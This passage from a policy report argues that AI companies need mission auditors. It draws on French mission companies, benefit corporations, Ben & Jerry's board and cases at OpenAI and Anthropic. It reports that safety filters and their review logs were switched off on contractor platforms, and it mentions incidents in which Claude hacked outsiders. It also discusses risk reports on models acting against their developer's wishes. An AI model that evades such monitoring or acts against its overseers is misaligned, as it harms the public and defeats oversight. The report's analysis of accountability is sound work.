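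METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. A mission auditor could publish a similar statement without disclosing any interviews.

The best arrangement is probably a full report for the board and a short yearly summary for the public. The summary would give the number of serious findings, how long each stayed open, how many deadlines the board extended, which risks it accepted and where managers refused access. OpenAI could publish the summary in the yearly mission report that its agreement with California requires, and Anthropic could publish it in its Public Benefit Report.

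Even these figures could mislead. The number of findings depends partly on the auditors' skill, and managers who know the number will be published will press harder to have findings downgraded. The age of open findings is harder to explain away, because a serious problem left open for 400 days reflects badly on a company no matter how many others its auditors found.

A board might still suppress a finding by leaving it out of the summary. When a listed American company changes its outside financial auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and ask the departing firm to state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account of any disagreements. No such rule covers the head of internal audit, but an AI company could adopt one voluntarily. If the board ignored her warnings, the head of internal audit could then resign and say publicly that she disagreed, even if she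 could not reveal what she had found.

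## How social missions are checked at other companies

Companies in other industries have let outsiders check their missions for years. The arrangements differ in who does the checking and, above all, in what a company loses if it fails the check. The French arrangement is the closest to a mission audit.

### France's mission companies

A 2019 law known as PACTE lets any French company call itself a *société à mission*, or mission company. To do so, it must write into its statutes a general purpose, social or environmental objectives, and a way of monitoring those objectives. The objectives must be precise enough to evaluate, according to Service-Public's *Business-to-Mission Status*, a French government guide. The company must also set up a mission committee, separate from its other governing bodies and with at least one employee on it. The committee reports to the shareholders' meeting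 every year and can demand any document it needs. A company with fewer than 50 employees may appoint one person instead of a committee.

An outside verifier then examines the company, usually within 18 months of its adopting the status and at least every two years after that. Verifiers must be officially accredited, can see every document relevant to their opinion and may inspect the company's sites. But unless the statutes provide otherwise, the company's management appoints the verifier, for up to six years at first and 12 in total, according to French Business Law's translation of the decree, *Article R210-21 of the French Commercial code*. The polluting plants in Gujarat also chose their auditors, but had to change them sooner.

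For each objective, the verifier assesses the resources the company used, whether they were adequate given how its business developed, the results it achieved, and any outside circumstances that got in the way. Under French Business Law's *Article A210-2 of the French Commercial code*, the verifier must then conclude that the company is meeting the objective, that it is not, or that it is impossible to tell. The company must publish the latest opinion on its website and keep it there for at least five years.

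If the verifier finds that the company is failing even one objective, the public prosecutor or any interested person, such as a competitor or an employee, can ask a court to strip the company of the title. The court can add a financial penalty to make the company comply. The same applies to a company that skips its verification or obstructs the verifier. Service-Public does not list an inconclusive opinion by itself as a ground for losing the title, so a company with poor records might be safer than one whose records clearly show a failure.

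### How a missed target can become a pass

CVE, a renewable energy company in Marseille, received its second verification in April 2026. The verifiers tested samples of data and questioned managers, the mission committee and outside stakeholders. They offered only limited assurance, which French verifiers call moderate. Cabinet de Saint Front's *Avis de l’Organisme Tiers Indépendant* (2026) records these results:

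| Objective | Suitable indicators? | Adequate resources? | All results achieved? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Human | Yes | Yes | No, with circumstances | Met |
| Social | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |

Under its human objective, CVE commits to putting people at the heart of the company. In 2025, it missed its targets for staff engagement and personal fulfilment after a market change led it to reorganise. The verifiers treated the market change as an outside circumstance that justified the misses, and concluded that CVE had met the objective.

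CVE may have had little choice, but the reorganisation was still its own response to commercial pressure, and a mission audit exists largely to find out what a company does under that pressure. The verifiers disclosed the misses, yet anyone who read only their conclusion would think CVE had kept its promises. It would be more honest for verifiers to give a separate verdict of "missed, for reasons the company could not control".

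The verifiers took their reasoning from a decision tree published by an association of mission companies. The law requires verifiers to consider outside circumstances, but the list of required contents does not specify how much those circumstances can excuse. An AI company could easily exploit such a rule. Governments, rivals and other outsiders affect all five of Anthropic's pillars, so its managers could blame almost any failure on outside circumstances.

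CVE's environmental objective has a different weakness. Some of its targets are for 2030, with no formal milestones before then. The verifiers said they could not reliably judge whether the company was on course, but still recorded its results as achieved. Without milestones, a company can fall further behind each year without missing a target until the final deadline.

### How many opinions reach the public

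The best available figures come from *Hors-série : Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission*, published by the French newsletter machineasens. The newsletter looked for audit opinions on 537 companies that had written a mission into their statutes between late 2019 and May 2022. Only 24% of the companies had published one, and 78% of the opinions it found were positive.

That makes about 129 published opinions, of which roughly 100 were positive and 28 were not. The newsletter does not separate the 28 into failures and inconclusive results. The 78% also probably overstates how well mission companies do overall, because a company with a bad opinion has more reason to keep it off its website. Some of the companies that published no opinion may never have hired a verifier. KPMG (2023) found a similar gap in a study of 50 mission companies, where 56% of the reports did not include the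 verifier's opinion.

No public authority checks whether mission companies publish, and the newsletter's author wants the government to appoint one. A company that hides its opinion risks losing its title only if somebody notices and goes to court. Some companies may not value the title much. CREDA (2021), a business law research centre, summarised a report to the French government that found the burdens of outside scrutiny outweighed the few advantages of the status.

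Verifiers may also be too close to the companies they assess. Avise (2024), an agency that supports social enterprises, says one of a verifier's first aims is to help a company clarify its purpose. A verifier who helps write an objective and later judges it is reviewing their own work, which cooling-off periods for internal auditors are meant to prevent.

The mission committee may do more good than the verifier. An empirical study by Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain (2025), *Sociétés à mission*, found that committees not only reviewed performance but also questioned whether managers' decisions fitted the objectives and pushed companies to reconsider options they had ruled out. A verifier who visits every two years usually arrives too late to do this. An AI company could pair its mission auditors with a similar committee that debates decisions while they are still open, so that the auditors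 would not have to advise on decisions they later audit.

### American benefit corporations

Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are incorporated, requires much less of its public benefit corporations. At least every two years, a company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Unless its charter or bylaws require more, the company doesn't have to publish the statement, use outside standards or have anyone check it. Anthropic exceeds this minimum by publishing its Public Benefit Report every year.

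The people a public benefit corporation is supposed to help cannot sue it for neglecting them. Only stockholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, and at a listed company they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investment funds could meet that threshold at Anthropic, but they would find it harder to prove their case because the most useful evidence would be in internal documents, including any mission audit that went only to the board.

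Most other states with benefit corporation laws are stricter on paper. They require a yearly public report that measures the company against a third party's standard, though usually not an audit. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by law professor Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one company in ten had complied. The finding is old, and many benefit corporations were then small and new, so it may not apply well to a large listed company. But it does suggest that few companies publish a report merely because a statute requires it.

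Minnesota revokes a public benefit corporation's status if the company does not file its yearly report. The rule is simple to enforce because nobody has to sue and an official can easily see whether a report has arrived. It cannot ensure that the report is true, but a board could take a similar approach by making part of executives' bonuses depend on the auditors receiving every record they asked for by a fixed date.

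### B Corp certification

Benefit corporations are easy to confuse with *B Corps*, companies certified by B Lab, an American non-profit. Certification is a private scheme, and companies of any legal form can apply, though B Lab usually requires them to change their governing documents so that directors must consider people other than shareholders.

For years, a company could qualify as a B Corp by scoring 80 points out of about 200 on a questionnaire about its treatment of workers, customers, communities and the environment. B Lab, which runs the certification, checked the answers. Points from one area could offset a low score in another, so a company with excellent recycling could make up for mediocre pay. In 2025, B Lab announced new standards that end this by setting minimum requirements in seven areas, including climate, human rights, fair work and government affairs.

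Mission auditors should adopt the same principle. If an AI company released an untested model, its discounts for charities should not improve the finding. B Lab also covers government affairs, which is useful because lobbying is one of the areas that safety audits leave out.

B Lab, which certifies companies as B Corps, measures them against its own general standards, not against the purpose each was founded to serve. It also depends on their fees, and critics say it has been too willing to certify big businesses. Dr. Bronner's, a soap maker and once one of the best-known B Corps, announced in 2025 that it would drop its certification to protest the inclusion of large multinationals. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, was a certified B Corp when the arrangement that protected its mission broke down in 2021.

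### The board that guarded Ben & Jerry's mission

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win over a company known for its progressive politics, Unilever agreed to give it a separate board with 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, and nine independent directors chose their own colleagues and successors. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the contracts gave the board primary responsibility for the social mission and let it block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged to be at odds with the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

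For two decades, Unilever and the board kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected that closing it would violate the mission.

In July 2021, the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, though it had also just published disappointing results. In June 2022, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both Israel and the territories. The board sued, settled that December, and sued again in 2024, saying Unilever had broken the settlement.

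An audit then became a means of pressure in the dispute. In 2025, Unilever told the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that received about $5 million a year from the company, to accept an audit of its donations or risk losing the money. Unilever cut off the funding that June, saying that the trustees had resisted "basic oversight". *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026) reports the Foundation's view that the payments were a contractual obligation. Whoever was right, a company's managers could use an audit in the same way against a body that protects the company's mission. Managers should therefore not be the only people who can commission a mission audit and set its scope.

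Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. A new bylaw limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's eight members had left by late January 2026, and that the two who stayed both had links to the parent company.

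On August 21, a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors and the Foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). The two claims that survived in full concern the settlement agreements, and the partly surviving claim concerns the changes to the board (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*, 2026). The judge has not yet decided whether any of the three is justified. Ben Cohen, one of the founders, is campaigning for Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's (Fortune, *They ain’t got no soul*, 2026).

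This shows mission directors at an AI company that a right to oversee the mission is worth little without a clear right to enforce it. The founding documents should specify who may go to court, who pays the lawyers, and whether the owner can change directors' terms while they are in office. They should also require the owner to make its promises specific enough for a court or an auditor to test. A payment with a date and an amount is much easier to enforce than a duty to respect a brand's integrity.

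### Whether mission directors answer to anyone

Fried and Reiter blame the structure. They call the Ben & Jerry's directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because the directors could override investors, chose their own successors and answered to nobody. A director who serves investors can lose her seat if profits fall, but a guardian could be removed only if a majority of the guardians asked for it, so Unilever could not dismiss them for serving the mission badly. Nobody could reward them for serving it well either, because no one can measure success at an open-ended mission.

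Critics of such arrangements usually expect guardians to do too little. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* suggests that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure safety. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. In their account, the guardians at Ben & Jerry's hurt Unilever's investors and got the opposite of what they wanted, since the licensee now has permanent rights instead of a temporary contract. Fried and Reiter see both failures again in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, after which many safety-minded researchers left the company.

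They concede that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked without open conflict for 20 years. They know of only three companies where guardians could override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three arrangements failed, but three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a related, confidential arbitration.

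*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an earlier law review article, offers a reply. It identifies the parent company as the unchecked party, since a sole shareholder can mistreat a mission-led subsidiary. Later events give this view some support. Unilever stopped the Foundation's funding, and a bylaw change removed three of the directors who were suing. The licensee got permanent rights because Unilever had the power to grant them, which suggests the guardians had too little control to carry out their decision, as well as too little accountability for making it.

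Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the mission. The contracts listed 11 priorities, such as sustainable sourcing and philanthropy, and required the mission to stay "nonpartisan". But the mission statement includes eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", so the directors could reasonably have read the mission more broadly. An auditor could not have settled that disagreement, but she could have shown the directors both passages and checked that they knew that Unilever controlled operations and that Israeli law, according to Fried and Reiter, forbade the licensee to refuse customers in the territories while selling elsewhere in Israel.

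Mission auditors would be most useful to guardians if they examined the guardians too. Each year, the auditors could check whether the trustees or mission directors had stayed within their powers, recorded their reasons and sought the facts they needed. That would answer part of Fried and Reiter's objection without giving investors control. Fried and Reiter prefer a rule that lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians, which Anthropic had when they wrote. They admit that such a rule makes guardians less able to protect the mission.

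### Measuring drift in microfinance

Microfinance lenders have faced accusations of mission drift for decades. They make small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away, and many began as charities and later took money from investors. Researchers usually check for drift by looking at the average loan size, often divided by the country's income per person. Poorer people tend to borrow less, so a rising average may mean a lender has moved to richer customers.

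Average loan size is easy to collect and hard to fake, but the same number can have opposite meanings. Suppose a lender has 100 customers who each borrow $200. If 50 of them build successful businesses and come back for $600 loans, the average doubles to $400 and the lender has served its mission. The average also doubles if the lender drops 50 of them and replaces them with shopkeepers who borrow $600 each, but then it has abandoned half of its customers.

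*On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) argues that drift is also hard to identify because a lender may add richer customers when the profit on their loans pays for more loans to the poor. A lender can also drift in other ways while its average loan stays small. Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a charity and sold shares to the public in 2007, made small loans to poor women at interest rates above 80% a year. Critics saw this as a betrayal of its mission, while defenders replied that high profits let it reach many more borrowers.

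In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Mersland and Strøm studied several hundred lenders. They looked at loan size and at whether lenders had shifted toward working in cities, lending to men, or making individual loans instead of group ones. They found no general drift across the industry, but higher profits and higher costs per customer went with larger loans, so an industry-wide average could hide drift at particular lenders.

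An auditor could separate the two cases in the example by tracking the size of *first* loans to new customers, which would rise only if the lender had started to recruit richer people. Similarly, if safety research's share of computing power at an AI company fell from 10% to 7%, a mission auditor could check whether safety teams had to give up experiments or whether the company's total computing power had grown faster than they could use it. She should choose such follow-up measures before she sees the results, because it is easy to find a reassuring explanation afterwards.

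### What seems to make verification bite

Most French mission companies in the newsletter's sample, and more than nine in ten of the early American benefit corporations, did not publish what the law required, and in most places nobody checked whether they had. An AI company's board should therefore name someone outside management who must confirm every year that the audit took place and that its summary was made public.

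A verifier also needs a standard that companies can fail. CVE's verifiers had access, accreditation and a legal right to issue a negative opinion, but their decision tree led to a pass despite missed targets. Yearly milestones, and minimum requirements that good results elsewhere cannot offset, would make such a pass harder to give. Taking the choice of verifier away from managers would also make it harder, though only the Gujarat experiment tested anything like that, and it changed several other things at once.

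The consequences of failing a check also matter, but it is hard to say how much. Losing the title of mission company would embarrass a brand that advertises its values, but might not matter to a firm that sells to other businesses. There seem to be no public figures on how often French courts have ordered a company to give up the title, or on how many companies quietly dropped it before a verifier could fail them.

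The largest gap in the evidence is whether any of these checks changes what companies do. Companies volunteer for missions and certificates, so the ones that join probably differed from the others to begin with. According to the French newsletter, a serious study of the status's effect on companies is impossible. A narrower test looks feasible. France could randomly assign accredited verifiers to some mission companies, let the others keep choosing their own, and compare how often each group receives a negative opinion.

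## What reviews of AI companies have caught and missed

Directors, lawyers, outside evaluators, journalists and staff have examined parts of AI companies' conduct, but no accredited verifier checks whether the companies keep to their missions. The table lists eight cases. The last column is a judgement about what mission auditors could have seen, since none of these companies is known to have had any.

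| Case | Kind | Who made it public | How long after | Could internal auditors have seen it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plans to end non-profit control (December 2024) | Weakening | OpenAI | Same day | Yes, in investment contracts |
| Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance (February 2025) | Weakening | Google | Same day | Only in drafts |
| OpenAI drops "safely" from the mission on its tax form | Possible weakening | A professor | About three months after the form's release | Yes, before filing |
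| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone (February 2026) | Weakening | Anthropic | Same day | Only in drafts |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT without telling its board (November 2022) | Gap in the board's information | A former director | 18 months | Yes, within days |
| OpenAI gives a safety team less computing power than it promised (2023–24) | Possible breach | Former staff | 10 months | Yes, within a quarter |
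| Anthropic leaves contractors' chats unfiltered (from May 2025) | Safeguard failure | Anthropic | 15 months | Probably |
| Anthropic understates how much AI speeds up its research (August 2026) | Misleading statement | Outside evaluators | 12 weeks | Yes, before publication |

In the first four cases, a company changed its promises or stated purpose in a public document, so nobody needed an audit to discover the change, though an auditor might have warned directors earlier. In the other four, people inside the company had information that the public, and sometimes the board, lacked.

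### Problems that never become public

Outsiders seldom hear about problems that staff catch and fix. In October 2024, however, Anthropic reported small lapses in following its safety framework. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and in others it might have left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the added risk minimal. Outsiders would probably never have found these lapses on their own.

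Public cases cannot show how often internal checks work. They leave out problems that staff fixed quietly, which makes internal checks look worse than they are, and problems that nobody has found, which makes them look better.

They also make candid companies look worse. Anthropic appears often in the table partly because it publishes long risk reports. Mowshowitz thought better of the company after reading its August 2026 report, assuming it had not silently left out the worst problems. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company with no recorded problems may have behaved better or disclosed less.

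### Promises changed in public

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a paper on corporate governance describes how staff leaks and press coverage pressured the company. The principles listed uses of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

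Google removed that list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. The new principles promise human oversight and projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh their foreseeable risks. The change gave Google more freedom to act and also made it harder to audit, because an auditor would find it much harder to check whether a project's benefits outweigh its risks than whether Google is building a weapon.

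OpenAI changed its mission statement with less publicity. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 describes a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 form, released in November 2025, describes the mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the new version omits "safely", and Fortune (2026) reported concerns that the company would give safety less weight. The new version also omits the phrase about financial return, which bears more directly on commercial pressure.

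This change is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, in its case against the restructuring, quotes the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, and the new wording matches it. Whoever filled in the form may have just copied that purpose. But the form still matters because, as Willison (2026) points out in comparing OpenAI's filings from 2016 to 2024, the tax authorities can use the statement to judge whether a non-profit is keeping to its mission. An internal auditor could have read the draft and asked whether the directors had approved the deletions.

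The restructuring was a much larger change. OpenAI's non-profit controlled its commercial arm, which capped investors' profits and passed anything above the cap to the non-profit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation free of the non-profit's control. The non-profit would receive shares to fund separate charitable projects. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to secure more investment. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a law review article, sums up their position as a claim that OpenAI could not achieve its public purpose without more private profit than a tax-exempt charity may allow.

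Critics replied in the open letter that safeguards Sam Altman told Congress were important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. The Future of Life Institute (2026) records that the non-profit still had control when the company completed its restructuring that October. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits.

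OpenAI's directors could have foreseen the pressure to restructure. According to press reports, investors who put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. By the time OpenAI published its plan that December, keeping the old structure had become very expensive. An auditor who reviewed every large contract for its effect on the mission could have warned the board before OpenAI signed the deal.

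Anthropic's central safety promise, made in 2023, was to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitments to slow down or stop even if rivals did not. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, argued in the press that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The new policy instead relied more on regular public risk reports.

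### The OpenAI board and its law firm

The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 said he had not been candid with them. Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples on a podcast the following May. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned the company's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

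An auditor could have checked the first two complaints in a day by comparing the board's minutes with the launch date, and the fund's ownership records with Altman's disclosures to directors. The third would have taken longer, because she would have had to compare what directors heard about each safety process with what staff had done. Even a small audit team could have given the board firm evidence a year before it acted. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so managers might have argued that the launch was too minor for the board. The auditor could then have asked the directors which launches they wanted to hear about.

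After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal had followed a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused it. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

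Toner's account does not necessarily contradict that finding, because directors can lose trust in an executive over what he tells them about safety without thinking that a particular product is dangerous. OpenAI published only the summary, so readers cannot judge how the firm dealt with this distinction. The two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a conclusion that let the company move on.

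The review was also narrower than a mission audit would be. The lawyers investigated why the board had dismissed Altman, not whether the company was keeping to its mission. The board responded with some useful changes, including a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. Legal scholars Fan and Nguyen would go further and amend corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Such a committee would still depend on managers for its facts unless it had its own auditors.

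### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Unnamed former staff told journalists that the team had never received its 20%.

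This case closely resembles the earlier hypothetical audit of safety research's share of computing power, and it shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. OpenAI had promised the computing power over four years, so it could have supplied little in the first year and still kept its word. Quarterly usage figures would have shown the shortfall by October 2023, about seven months before the team's leaders left. The auditor could not yet have reported a breach, but she could have told directors that the company would miss its target at the current rate.

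OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had more to do. In October 2024, OpenAI also closed a team that advised on its readiness for advanced AI. In February 2026, it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created 16 months earlier to promote the company's mission. OpenAI described the move as a routine reorganisation.

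A team's work can continue after the company closes the team. An auditor could track the people and projects and report six months later how many remained and whether anyone senior was responsible for them. But the closures show that a team makes a poor mission auditor if managers can close it, because they can do so for ordinary organisational reasons without disputing its findings.

### Eleven months without filters

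Anthropic's most serious reported failure was a gap in the filters that block conversations about making biological weapons. The company first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not cover platforms where outside contractors rated and tested models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

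The gap was hard to notice because, according to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off the filters and also the logs that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. An auditor who sampled those logs would have found nothing wrong.

The auditor could have found the gap by starting with payments to suppliers, which would have led her to the contractors. She could then have asked for a list of every way they could reach a model, and sent a harmless test message through each route that should trigger the filter. This would have exposed the failure. If she had run the test every quarter and traffic was steady, the company would have found the gap after at most 36 million messages. But she would have needed to make her own list of routes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the contractor platforms, so the safety team's list would probably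 have omitted them too.

After Anthropic learned of the gap, it used one of its models to search the old messages. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

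That conclusion is probably right, but 30 conversations is a small sample to base it on. Anthropic itself wrote that an attacker could probably have got hired for such an exercise, because dangerous questions would have looked like part of the job. If staff drew the 30 from the 378 flged conversations, they could have found no misuse even if about 35 of the 378 were harmful. A mission auditor would have asked staff to read all 378, which the company could easily have done.

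Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the overall risk from "very low" to "low" and warned that it might have other, similar problems it did not know about. In April 2026, an outside tip had exposed another failure that routine checks had missed, as happens in many fraud cases. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The access lasted several weeks, though Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out.

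### A speed-up of almost two

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because very fast progress could leave the company too little time to test each model. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold in Anthropic's framework is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

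Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the report, which put the central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. METR had access to the private version of the report and calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

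Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because no one can measure research speed that precisely. It also did not address the word "expect" in the framework. A company that thinks it is just below a threshold and whose models keep improving has good reason to expect to cross it. In an amended prospectus on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected rather than what it had observed.

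An internal auditor could have compared the two versions before publication and asked why readers would not see the company's doubts. This would have saved 12 weeks and required no expertise in AI.

Estimating the true speed-up would have been much harder. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. A score combining many benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions about those benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9. Staff polls suggested that employees felt about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year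 earlier.

People without internal data had not seen the change clearly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed apart from one jump. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

### What reviewers could see

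METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much an audit depends on access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not support it. The staff survey behind the argument was too small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that any auditor who recounted the responses would have caught.

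In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, on the risk that models act against the company's wishes. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

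For the November assessment, METR had interviews, unreleased benchmark scores and training data, but readers could check less of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the framework, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. An internal auditor could show the directors all of this evidence, since directors are entitled to see the company's secrets.

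In August, Anthropic gave one of its own models access to staff messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the company's draft report on misalignment was misleading. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review describing the draft as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised the redaction of an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not expand the report to address them. The review cost almost nothing and found real problems, though a company's own model is hardly independent.

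Several of these errors made Anthropic look safer than its evidence justified. So did a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later walked the letter back, and that Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. In at least one case, Anthropic leaned the other way. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". An auditor could count the errors in each direction across all of the company's public safety statements to see whether it tended to err on the side of reassurance.

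### When changing a promise serves the mission

Managers at all three companies defended their changes as responses to competition or the need for money. They could be right, because a promise made in 2023 rested on guesses about rivals, governments and technology, and keeping it after those guesses proved wrong could harm the people it was meant to protect. If Anthropic stopped training and less careful companies took its customers, the world might be no safer. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful developer raises standards for the whole industry. He argues that this works much better if that developer is at the frontier.

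The February 2026 policy gives this view some support. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but expanded the public reporting that later revealed the missing filters. A promise to pause that the company would never have kept may have been worth less than reports that exposed real failures. But the first of those reports appeared while the filters were off and missed the problem.

The argument about competition also needs checking, because a company can make it for as long as it has rivals and could use it to justify dropping one burdensome promise after another. An auditor could ask managers what specifically had changed since they made the promise and what would lead them to restore it. Google's executives could have said which contracts the old principles prevented, and Anthropic's could say how many rivals would have to agree to a pause before Anthropic would join.

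A smaller change in 2026 shows why auditors should keep the old wording. Anthropic used to apply its highest biological weapons threshold to models that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update since February, and the threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be better, since many useful tools could count as significant help. But an auditor would have to tell directors that the models might have crossed the old threshold.

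She should also list every change to the company's commitments, including those that made them stricter. If the list showed that the company nearly always loosened its commitments when keeping them was about to cost money, directors would have good evidence of drift, even if each change had a sensible reason.

### Whether corporate structure makes a difference

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, is the broadest attempt to compare AI companies' conduct with their missions. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Google, an ordinary corporation; Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust; and OpenAI, which has been a non-profit, a capped-profit hybrid and a public benefit corporation. If a company's structure protected its mission, the three companies should behave differently, and OpenAI's conduct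 should have changed as its structure did.

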